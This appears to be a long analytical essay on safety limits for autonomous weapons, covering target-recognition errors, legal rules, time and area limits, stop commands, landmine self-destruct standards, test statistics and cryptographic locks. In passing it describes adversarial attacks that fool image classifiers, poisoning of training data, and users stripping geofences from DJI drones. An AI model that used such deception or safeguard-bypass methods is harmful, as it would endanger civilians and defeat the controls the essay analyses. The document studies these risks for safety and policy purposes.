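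One reason is the vagueness of legal terms, which Sauer defends and which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture" in 1961. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable" as an example. It recommends coding only the law that can and should be executable, a category in which it includes rules for operating machines.

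Some of the law of war can be written as code. A program can enforce "do not attack within 300 metres of a hospital on this list" if someone chooses the distance and keeps the list up to date. The rule against "excessive" civilian harm is harder to encode because "excessive", like "reasonable", calls for judgement. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that people must weigh the threat against the risks of responding to it in each situation, and that this will usually involve some human control.

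Armed forces sometimes set a numerical limit on civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines how language models choose targets, uses the Non-combatant Casualty Value from US military practice as its threshold for acceptable harm. A program can compare an estimate of civilian harm with such a limit. But the limit is a policy choice, and the harm from an attack that stays below it may still be excessive if the target has very little military value.

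Even a fixed limit leaves choices to the programmer. Suppose the limit is two expected civilian deaths per strike. One strike is certain to kill two civilians, while another has a one in ten chance of killing twenty and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of two, so the program treats them alike, though a commander might not. The limit also applies to each strike separately, so a hundred strikes could all comply and together kill 200 civilians. A programmer can also limit the worst case or the total, but has to choose a number for each.

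The idea of building the law into a system's design continues in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture". Its discussion of defence covers the legal review of new weapons as well as the three duties that apply to every attack.

### Recognising targets when conditions change

Even a perfectly written rule gives the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Recognition software learns from example images, and it often does worse when the images it processes in use differ from those examples. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. Snow, smoke, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar vehicle can cause it.

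*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured how well publicly available detectors work on military scenes. The team came from research institutes and arms companies, including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. They ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from military and testing sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The images were unpublished, so they could not have been in the detectors' training data.

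The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent. This score combines how well a detector finds objects, avoids reporting objects that aren't there, and marks their positions, so it isn't the percentage of correct answers. All the detectors performed poorly on small objects seen from the air, which is how people would appear in images from many drones. Extra training on civilian drone images improved the results on aerial images but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

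The detectors only had to sort objects into "person" and "vehicle", and Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and civilian cars in the same class. So these scores measure performance on a much easier task than distinction. Armed forces can presumably do better with their own training images, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude are still crucial. Those images help with vehicles and places an army has photographed, but less in a war somewhere new.

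An enemy can deliberately change the conditions a detector faces by using camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested them on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. Performance dropped substantially, even though most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The types included the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, and confusing these two tanks could lead a weapon to fire on its own side.

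Stein and colleagues then used image generators to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers the gain was only 4.4 points, and the generator needed extra training on real examples. The method takes few resources and works well for camouflage that engineers can anticipate, but an enemy could use a kind they did not anticipate.

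Another approach is to have the software detect when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines whether such detectors work and how quickly. It also reports that even large models built for aerial and satellite images may withstand some kinds of shift and not others. A delay that hardly matters on a search-and-rescue flight could be too long for a weapon, because the warning has to arrive before the weapon fires. Radar systems face the same problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, lists new target types, unseen conditions, jamming and deliberate deception among the challenges for such software.

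Deception goes further than camouflage, because it exploits quirks of the software that people don't share. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slight changes to an image made software classify a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. Another team used a cheap projector to alter the light on a real stop sign, and software classified it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also corrupt the training data before anyone builds the weapon. Amoroso and colleagues argue that no software patch can remove these weaknesses, because they are inherent in how current systems learn, and that a person in the loop would not mistake the bus for an ostrich.

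Newer defences reduce the damage but don't remove the weakness. *ARMOR* (2026) attacked object detectors for aerial images and added bad weather. An undefended detector's confidence score fell from 0.47 to 0.23, and the score of a detector with ordinary extra training fell from 0.65 to about 0.35. A detector with the paper's own defence still scored 0.54 or 0.61, depending on the attack. On drone footage of a crowded car park, though, the defence did no better than others against the weaker of the two attacks. These scores measure the detectors' confidence, not their accuracy.

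A weapon with something like Arkin's governor holds its fire when its confidence in a target falls below the required certainty. If an enemy makes the software less confident that a tank is a tank, the score may fall below that threshold, which saves the tank and leaves no civilian worse off. Making a turtle look like a rifle is more dangerous, because a false identification with a high score passes the governor's check on certainty.

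### Twenty combatants among a thousand people

When civilians greatly outnumber combatants, a recogniser can classify nearly everyone correctly and still be wrong about half the people it flags as combatants. Suppose 1,000 people are in an area, of whom 20 are combatants, and the recogniser flags 95 per cent of combatants and 2 per cent of civilians. It flags 19 combatants (0.95 × 20) and about 20 civilians (0.02 × 980). It has classified about 98 per cent of the people correctly, but a weapon that attacked everyone it flagged would attack slightly more civilians than combatants.

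This happens because civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among combatants. Laboratory tests can miss this effect if they use equal numbers of combatants and civilians, because about 98 per cent of the same recogniser's flags would then be correct. An officer who sets the required certainty from that result would expect one flag in fifty to be wrong, but in the field half of them would be.

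To make 95 per cent of the flags correct in the original area, the engineers would have to cut the error rate among civilians from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so that the recogniser flagged only one civilian. They could require more certainty before each flag, but the recogniser would then miss more combatants. They could also require two sensors to agree. If the sensors erred independently, both would wrongly flag only 0.02 × 0.02 × 980, or about 0.4 civilians, while still flagging 18 combatants. But a farmer with a long tool on his shoulder may look armed to both sensors, and the second sensor would then help little.

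The next table applies the same recogniser, with the same error rates, in other settings. The numbers of people and transmitters are invented.

| Setting | Military targets flagged | Civilians or civilian objects flagged | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 combatants among 1,000 people | 19 | About 20 | About half |
| 900 combatants among 1,000 people | 855 | 2 | About 1 in 430 |
| 20 military radars and 5 similar civilian transmitters | 19 | 0.1 on average | About 1 in 190 |

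The second row supports Arkin's preference for wars between states, at least where most civilians have left the battlefield. But the recogniser hasn't improved, so each civilian who stayed still has a 1 in 50 chance of being flagged.

The third row shows why radars are easier targets for an autonomous weapon than people. A military radar emits a signal that few civilian objects resemble, so the weapon has far fewer chances to make a mistake. The error rates should also be lower than in this example, since software can measure a signal, while a person's status may depend on what they intend to do. Amoroso and colleagues report that defensive systems that attack only objects, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, meet little objection, while the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

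Limiting a weapon to one type of target does not ensure that no civilians are nearby. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on radars, compares each signal with a database to rule out friendly ones. But as Sharkey points out, it cannot tell whether a radar it has correctly identified is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. To protect the school, someone has to know it is there and keep the munition away, for example by limiting where and when the munition may search.

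## Limits on time and place, and ways to stop a weapon

A limit on how long a weapon may search, like a boundary on a map, works without any judgement about civilians. A clock can end a search after an hour even if the software has badly misread the scene. Such limits are therefore easier to build and test than a legal check like Arkin's governor, and diplomats have agreed on them, at least provisionally. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, wrote that states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. It added that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The group had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope in an earlier report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal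 autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

None of these limits binds anyone yet. UNODA (2026), the United Nations office for disarmament, lists a later version of the draft from June 2026. During their new two-year mandate, the experts may advise on, among other things, whether a future instrument should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

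### What each limit needs

Every limit depends on some piece of equipment. The table shows what can go wrong if that equipment fails and the designer has not planned for the failure.

| Limit | What it needs | What can happen if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | An accurate position and a stored map | The weapon attacks outside the area |
| Maximum duration | A clock that keeps running | The weapon goes on searching after its time is up |
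| Target type | Sensors and a target profile | The weapon attacks something that resembles its target |
| Number of attacks | A counter, or a fixed supply of ammunition | A counter that resets after a restart allows more attacks |
| Self-destruction | A timer and a working detonator | A live weapon stays where it landed |
| Self-deactivation | A part that runs out, such as a battery | The weapon stays dangerous for longer than planned |
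| Stop command | A radio link, and software that still responds | The weapon carries on |

Unlike the other methods, self-deactivation relies on a battery or something similar running out. This happens on its own, whereas a self-destruct charge has to fire and a stop command has to reach the weapon.

Two weapons that home in on radars clearly show the effect of a time limit. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours, with HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. A person launches HARM at a known or likely radar and can consider whether that radar is in a city, but a person launching a Harpy can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars in general in the area it will search.

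Suppose that both weapons mistake a certain type of civilian transmitter for a military radar, and that one comes within range, on average, once in every ten hours of searching. The chance of meeting one is then less than 1 per cent during HARM's flight and about 22 per cent during the Harpy's. The rate is invented, and the comparison leaves out the Harpy's wider search area, which would increase the difference.

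Boulanin and colleagues give another reason to keep a weapon's operating time short. The operator checks the area before launch, but afterwards civilians may enter it and soldiers may surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a weapon that operates for longer needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and more control over who can enter it. At sea, that control might be an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and on land, a barrier with warning signs. Access is harder to control in a town.

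A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it. If a gun fires at a new target every five seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to spot a fault and press stop, it attacks four wrong targets before it stops. If it must get new permission after every two attacks, it attacks only two before it has to wait. The Harpy has such a cap built in because it destroys itself in its only strike. Scharre contrasts it with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out.

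Stop commands are not always dependable. Defense One's 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software "kill switch" works only if the radio link still works and the weapon still responds to commands. The operators of the Patriot air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could at least reach the machine and disable it, which nobody can do with a drone 200 kilometres behind enemy lines.

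The article suggests borrowing "circuit breakers" from stock exchanges. In May 2010 automated trading drove the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge. A weapon could similarly halt after an unusual number of attacks in one minute. But an army can halt only its own weapons, while an exchange can stop all its traders at once. The trigger is also harder to choose. A burst of attacks may mean that the software has failed, or that a ship is defending itself against forty real missiles, which could sink it if its weapons halted.

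### When the radio link is lost

A designer can make a weapon safer by letting it attack only while it keeps receiving permission, rather than until it receives a stop command. The weapon then also stops attacking if it loses the link, but this means anyone with a jammer can stop it.

Someone has to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses its link will stop, return or continue. A ground robot can stop where it is, but an aircraft has to circle, land or destroy itself. Circling uses up fuel, and landing may let the enemy capture the weapon. Self-destruction can drop wreckage on people below.

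Returning saves the weapon but requires a reliable position fix, and an enemy who jams the link may well jam satellite navigation too. The weapon's own side must also recognise the returning weapon without a radio signal to identify it.

If a weapon loses its communications link, continuing the attack is the only option that completes the mission. It is also the most dangerous option for civilians, because nobody can call off the attack if a bus full of passengers pulls up beside the target. Boulanin and colleagues expect adversaries to jam links to force a change in how much control people have. They conclude that a weapon for contested areas needs stricter onboard limits, including a restricted target type and an automatic fail-safe.

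The choice can change during a flight. A drone on its way to the target area needs less supervision than one that is armed and searching, so it could keep flying without a link but not start an attack. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, similarly proposes that a weapon lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A drone with a jammed link might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track a target, relay data or go home. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

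Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens when the signal comes back. US policy already requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to stop or consult its operator, but he finds no explicit standard for restoring permission to fire afterwards. If software restores it at the first good reading, an enemy can switch the permission on and off with short bursts of interference, and perhaps choose when the weapon may fire. Under his rule, the weapon would lose permission immediately and regain it only after a period of good data, confirmation from an independent source, or a new decision by the operator.

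Oktenli expects the objection that an enemy could jam continuously to create a safe area for its forces. He replies that leaving a weapon with full permission to attack would not defeat the jamming, and would only let the weapon fire despite the uncertainty. That is a good reason to accept the drawback, but his rule can make it worse. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean data before it may attack again, an enemy who transmits for one second in every 20 can keep it from attacking indefinitely. The jammer would be transmitting only 5 per cent of the time, and Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate. Independent sensors would help, provided that the same interference did not affect them all. His proposal has not been tested in trials, and he accepts that the right delay for a ship's last defence would be wrong for a munition circling near civilians.

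### What landmines show about self-destruction

Landmines have always had to work without a radio link, and states have already set numerical requirements for how they must stop working. These requirements are in the technical annex to the CCW's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, which entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record.

The annex covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance. States must design and build them so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that with both mechanisms no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

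If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to 10 may still work after four months. To get from 1,000 to 10, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that failed to explode (assuming none self-destructs late). This is plausible because the protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. If the battery also powers the self-destruct timer and dies early, the mine won't destroy itself, but it will also stop working as a mine.

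A deactivated mine still contains explosive, and someone clearing a field cannot tell it from a live one by looking. Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets them off if anyone tampers with them. The protocol addresses part of this problem by banning designs in which that device can still work after the mine has deactivated.

Hand-laid mines don't need these mechanisms if they are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. This limit depends on people staying there. If enemy action forces an army out of the area, the protocol releases it from the duty. The enemy must then maintain the protection as far as feasible, but the fence may be unguarded in the meantime. A timer inside the mine keeps running no matter who holds the ground. An army may use certain mines that throw fragments in one direction for up to 72 hours without a fence, if the unit that placed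 them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

States accepted these numbers partly because they kept some flexibility. They could wait up to nine years before applying the self-destruction rules to mines they had already produced. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no failure rate and requires a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

The annex sets a design standard but does not prescribe a test, and the protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but no inspectors. A claimed rate can differ widely from the rate in the field, because a manufacturer may measure new mines on a dry range, while a clearance team finds mines that spent years in a warehouse, hit rock and then lay in freezing mud. If the true rate after 120 days were 1 in 100, 100 of the 10,000 mines would still work, instead of 10.

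To work out the field rate, a clearance team needs to know how many mines were scattered. The annex requires armies to record the number and type of scattered mines, the estimated area, the date and time, and the self-destruction period. The team can then divide the number of working mines that remain by the number recorded and compare the result with the manufacturer's claim, provided that the army kept honest records and the team searched the whole area.

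Small errors in the claimed failure rate matter more for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Most of the bombs should explode on impact, and a self-destruct fuze is meant to detonate the rest. If an army fires 100 munitions containing 200 bombs each, a failure rate of 1 per cent leaves 200 unexploded bombs, and a rate of 5 per cent leaves 1,000.

The mine rules show that states can agree on a measurable limit without agreeing on what human control means. But the permitted times would be far too long for an autonomous weapon that moves. While a mine that stays active for 30 days is dangerous in only one place, a vehicle could travel in that time to places its operator never considered.

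### How many trials are enough

The annex's two rates require very different amounts of testing. The 3,000 or so trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 are one case of a general formula. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, a mechanism must pass n independent trials without a failure, where n brings the chance of doing so by luck, (1 − p)ⁿ, down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

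For a limit of 10 per cent, 29 trials are enough. For small rates, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million trials.

If the mechanism fails once, testers need about 4,740 trials in total instead of 3,000 to reach the same confidence. They have to plan for this before testing starts, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes approve a mechanism that does not meet the limit.

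Since the results hold only for the conditions tested, covering ten sets of conditions to the same standard takes 30,000 trials. Testers will also miss some conditions. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but testers had not discovered that crossing it would affect the software.

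The number of tests is harder to interpret for software. Mechanical timers vary from one copy to the next, so each of 3,000 timers tested adds evidence. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a test on that input adds nothing after the first run. Testers have to vary the situations, and a change to the program can invalidate results from the old version.

Reading the code is also unlikely to reveal every error. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous checks. At the lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size he gives for the F-35 fighter, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might be harmless. NASA eliminated all known errors in its space shuttle software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers. A clock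 that switches off the weapon can be far smaller than either program, which is a strong argument for keeping it separate from the software that recognises targets.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

Testing usually produces a failure rate for one weapon, but Scharre argues that armies should also ask how many could fail at once. One soldier may fire on a friendly vehicle, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Identical weapons run the same software, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause them all to fail, and an enemy who finds a way to deceive one can deceive the others.

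A low average error rate can hide this risk. Suppose 1,000 human crews each make one attack per operation, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of choosing the wrong target. They will make about 10 wrong attacks per operation, and seldom more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 autonomous weapons share a fault that appears in one operation out of 1,000 and makes every weapon attack the wrong target. They average one wrong attack per operation, a tenth of the human figure, but all 1,000 wrong attacks happen in the same operation. If those attacks hit another country's troops during a crisis, the low average won't matter much.

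Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's destructive power, speed, range and ammunition supply, the kind of target, and how long people need to intervene. For a fleet, he adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of the same type in use at one time. He was writing about safety and assumed that the weapons could usually do their job lawfully.

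He is a little generous to people in this comparison. A headquarters that sends every crew the same wrong map can cause hundreds of identical mistakes without any software. Still, some crews may notice a playground where the map shows a barracks, while identical programs would all respond the same way.

Limits on time, area and the number of attacks can reduce the potential damage even if nobody can predict the fault. Imagine 1,000 drones with four missiles each. With no limits, a shared fault could cause 4,000 wrong attacks. If the army launches only 50 drones at a time, and each needs new permission after one attack, the same fault causes at most 50 wrong attacks, as long as someone checks the results before allowing more launches or attacks. Scharre partly agrees. He thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings.

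He doubts that safeguards can eliminate the risk in complex systems, because the safeguards can fail too. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Several automatic safety systems started within 13 seconds, but someone had left a vital valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. A person with a stop button may likewise be able to intervene but not know that anything is wrong.

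The reply is therefore much stronger for some limits than for others. If one program recognises targets, checks the map and counts the attacks, a single fault can disable all three functions in every weapon at once, and the calculation that gave 50 wrong attacks no longer applies. A separate clock with its own power supply removes some of that risk, and physical limits remove more. A drone with one warhead can attack only once. If it carries fuel for 40 minutes, it cannot search for three hours, although its owner could fit a bigger tank.

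## Locks against operators, captors and hackers

Changing a drone's stored map or time limit may take only a command, whereas fitting a bigger fuel tank takes a workshop. Engineers therefore use locks to limit whose commands a drone accepts. A lock is hardware and software that lets only people with the right secret use or alter a weapon.

Governments agree in general terms that new weapons need such protection. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed a non-binding principle that states developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and false data. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* (Van de Pol, 2021), a master's thesis at Leiden University, quotes the principle and a 2018 warning from the US Government Accountability Office that the Defense Department probably had an entire generation of weapons designed without adequate consideration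 of cybersecurity. The auditors also thought that adding it late was harder and more expensive. Even if a weapon is kept off other networks, attackers may get in through its radio, its radar or the port that mechanics use.

### What a lock is made of

A weapon that takes orders by radio needs a way to tell its headquarters' orders from an enemy's. With authenticated commands, the sender attaches a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The weapon's computer repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match. Each message also carries a counter or a time, so that an enemy cannot record a genuine order to attack and replay it later.

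Software signing applies a similar check to programs. The developer signs each program with a private key, and the weapon holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. A captor who reads the public key from the weapon still cannot sign their own programs.

The captor might try to replace the public key instead, and start-up checks guard against that. When someone switches the weapon on, a small program in read-only memory checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the targeting software. If any check fails, the weapon stays off.

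Protected key storage is usually a separate chip that calculates with a secret key without releasing it. The last component is a circuit that erases the keys or disables the weapon when it detects that someone has opened the casing.

| Component | Malfunction | Enemy at a distance | Captor | The weapon's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Reject garbled messages | Stop forged orders, but not jamming or false sensor data | Help only while the key stays secret | Stop a unit without the key, but not the state |
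| Signed software | Stops damaged files, but not the developer's own errors | Stops hostile updates | Stops altered programs while the original computer is in place | Stops a unit, but the state can sign any change |
| Start-up checks | Catch corrupted programs | Catch altered programs at the next restart | Stop altered programs while the original computer is in place | Stop a unit, but not the state |
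| Protected key storage | No help | Little help | Makes it hard to copy keys from a captured weapon | Stops a unit copying keys, but the state can issue more |
| Circuits that detect opening | No help, and may cause false alarms | No help | Erase the keys or disable the weapon | Deter a unit, but the state's engineers can service them |

Protection against malfunction is weak because a signature shows who approved a program, not whether it works. If the developer signs software that mistakes buses for tanks, every signature check will still pass.

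Hackers are a bigger danger to autonomous weapons than to older ones, as Defense One explained. An enemy who exploited a flaw in a crewed fighter's computers might ground it, but could hardly take control of it with the pilot in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted drone, the enemy would have to reproduce its controls. To use an autonomous weapon, the enemy may only need to change its general instructions, because the weapon carries out the rest itself.

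### The coded lock on nuclear weapons

The best precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists those the lock is meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies, who were the original reason for it.

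Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in Germany and Turkey where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. The visible sign of American control was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

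President Kennedy halted the spread of these weapons among the allies, and Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, rushed to develop a lock. Early versions were combination locks with three or four digits, and some of the four-digit locks let two people each hold half the code. Later versions took six digits, then twelve, and limited the number of attempts. Six digits allow a million codes. A machine trying one a second could try them all in under 12 days, but a captor limited to ten attempts would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the right one.

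Designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about someone bypassing the lock. They put the lock deep inside the weapon and made sure that tampering would leave the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilt it. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even a captor with the drawings and a national laboratory's skills was believed to be unable to set the weapon off without the code. The details are secret, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

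The designers treated accidents and tampering as separate problems and built different devices for them. Two independent switches keep electricity away from the detonators in an accident. The designers wanted each switch to fail in no more than one accident in 1,000, so both would fail in no more than one in a million.

Several circumstances favoured the lock. The United States had only thousands of these weapons, and kept them in guarded stores with trained custodians and a system for distributing codes. Nuclear weapons are also very hard to rebuild, so a captor who destroyed the electronics would have nuclear material but no working bomb. Most importantly, the US government owned the weapons and wanted them locked, and it kept the codes from the people it wanted to restrain.

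Even so, adoption was slow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks, partly because the locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the US Defense Secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no lock, and fitting them all took two more years. The Navy left the locks off its weapons at sea, where capture was unlikely and communication with submarines was difficult.

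According to a well-known story, American missile crews used a code of eight zeros. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that this story confuses permissive action links with another kind of control. Either kind of control offers little protection if its owner chooses a code that anyone can guess.

These locks are also mainly useful before a war. According to *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, the locks are meant to keep warheads safe in transit and storage, and no command system can reconcile tight control with the flexibility that war requires. A nuclear weapon may never be unlocked, but an army buys attack drones to use every day, so much of the time they will be unlocked and in the hands of the people the locks are supposed to restrain.

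### The same lock on a cheap drone

An army could in principle put these components into a small attack drone. Phones and payment cards already contain several of them. The first difficulty is the number of keys.

Suppose an army gives 10,000 drones the same key, and a captor has a 1 in 100 chance of extracting it from any one drone. After capturing 100 drones, the captor has a 63 per cent chance of having the key (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which would let them forge orders to all the drones still flying. If every drone has its own key, each extracted key exposes only one drone, but the army must get the right key to the right crew 10,000 times, often under fire and sometimes without a network.

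Locks also sometimes block people who are entitled to open them. If a lock wrongly blocks one launch in 200, the army loses 50 launches out of 10,000. A crew that has seen a lock stop a drone from starting during an attack will look for a way to remove the lock, and its commander may well help. Tamper-detection circuits can also give false alarms, because a hard landing can resemble someone opening the case with a screwdriver.

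If a lock adds $50 to the price of a $500 drone, a budget that would have bought 1,000 drones buys 909. The lock also protects less than it would on a nuclear weapon, because the motors, battery and explosive in a cheap drone are ordinary parts. A captor who cannot use the computer can throw it away and reuse the rest, including the explosive. The lock is still useful if it stops him from commanding other drones or reading the maps.

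### Flight zones on commercial drones

Locks on cheap aircraft have been tried longest on civilian drones. In 2013 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, began building no-fly zones around airports into its software. Its drones would not take off inside a zone, and stopped at the edge if they reached one in flight. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company added central Washington. Later that year it announced a system that would let users with verified accounts unlock some zones, because some people, such as airport inspectors, had good reasons to fly there. In 2017 DJI blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using small drones as weapons.

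By then users were removing the limits. Hobbyists shared altered software, and at least one company sold modifications. DJI closed gaps with updates, but owners could decline to install them. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones, some with modified software.

DJI itself then withdrew the strictest limits. In January 2025 it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, a year after a similar change in much of Europe. It argued that operators bear final responsibility for their flights, and that regulators now have other tools, such as the identification signal that most drones must broadcast.

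The zones probably prevented many careless flights, though nobody can measure how many. They were much weaker against anyone determined to fly, because the check ran on a device that the user owned and could take apart. They also depended on DJI's policy, since no law had required the company to block those flights, and it could relax the limit for a whole country by changing its software.

### Ukraine's list of Starlink terminals

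A lock is harder to remove if the check happens somewhere the user cannot reach. Ukraine tried this in 2026 with Starlink, the satellite internet service that the American company SpaceX operates.

In January, Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said these drones flew low and resisted jamming, and that operators could steer them in real time over long distances. In UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, he calls a list of approved terminals "the only technical solution".

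The government's resolution of 1 February allows only verified Starlink terminals and those of the armed forces and security services to operate in Ukraine, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Міністр оборони повідомив про запуск верифікації терміналів Starlink в Україні*. It lasts until 30 days after martial law ends. A ministry updates the list of permitted terminals every day and sends it to SpaceX. Soldiers register their terminals through DELTA, a military data platform, and the plan was to disconnect every unverified device, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine implementing Starlink registration to counter Russian use of US-produced terminals*.

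The defence ministry also added a speed limit, so that approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to Censor.NET's *Starlink registration* (2026). The list of approved terminals cuts off any that Russia has smuggled in, while the speed limit makes a terminal stolen from a Ukrainian household much less useful on a fast drone. The speed limit also applies during the hours before a theft is reported and the next day's list goes out.

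Ukraine's own drones had to be exempt from the speed limit on Starlink terminals. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, said in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that after SpaceX blocked Russian users in the occupied territories, ordinary terminals lost their connection at average speeds above about 70 kilometres an hour. Special military accounts, he said, had no such limit.

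The measures seem to have worked, although the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Fedorov reported "real results" from SpaceX's first steps as early as 1 February, and in October Lyukov described the Russians as blocked. Starlink had an advantage over DJI's zones because a terminal is useless without the satellites. SpaceX can use its own equipment to refuse service, so a Russian engineer who takes a terminal apart does not gain access to the network.

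This advantage disappears if the weapon doesn't need a network. The drones in this case were remotely operated, so cutting the link stopped the pilot from controlling them. A lock on the link might even encourage an army to buy autonomous weapons, which can operate without a link.

### When the owner does the tampering

All of these locks restrain people who lack a key. The state that owns an autonomous weapon has the keys, the weapon itself and access to the engineers who designed the lock, so it can unlock the weapon or have the lock removed.

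Some weapons under human control could be made fully autonomous with only a software change, according to Gubrud and Altmann (2013) in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban. If a weapon already finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself but waits for a person's "go" signal, the change could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Remotely operated weapons with good sensors and general-purpose computers might need only a new program. Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare this option for weapons they had officially declared to be under human control.

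Signed software strengthens the owner's position. The weapon rejects a sergeant's changes to the program because they lack the state's signature, but it installs any change the state signs. A state with 5,000 such drones could convert them all by signing one file, whereas fitting them with bigger fuel tanks would take months and leave visible traces.

Gubrud and Altmann thought a state would find it hard to hide the extensive development that a militarily useful autonomous weapon would need, including tests in which it operated by itself. The argument has some force, especially for swarms, which have to practise together. But engineers could do part of the work during remotely operated flights that would look normal to an observer. The software could choose targets in the background while a person commanded every shot, and the engineers could compare the two sets of choices afterwards.

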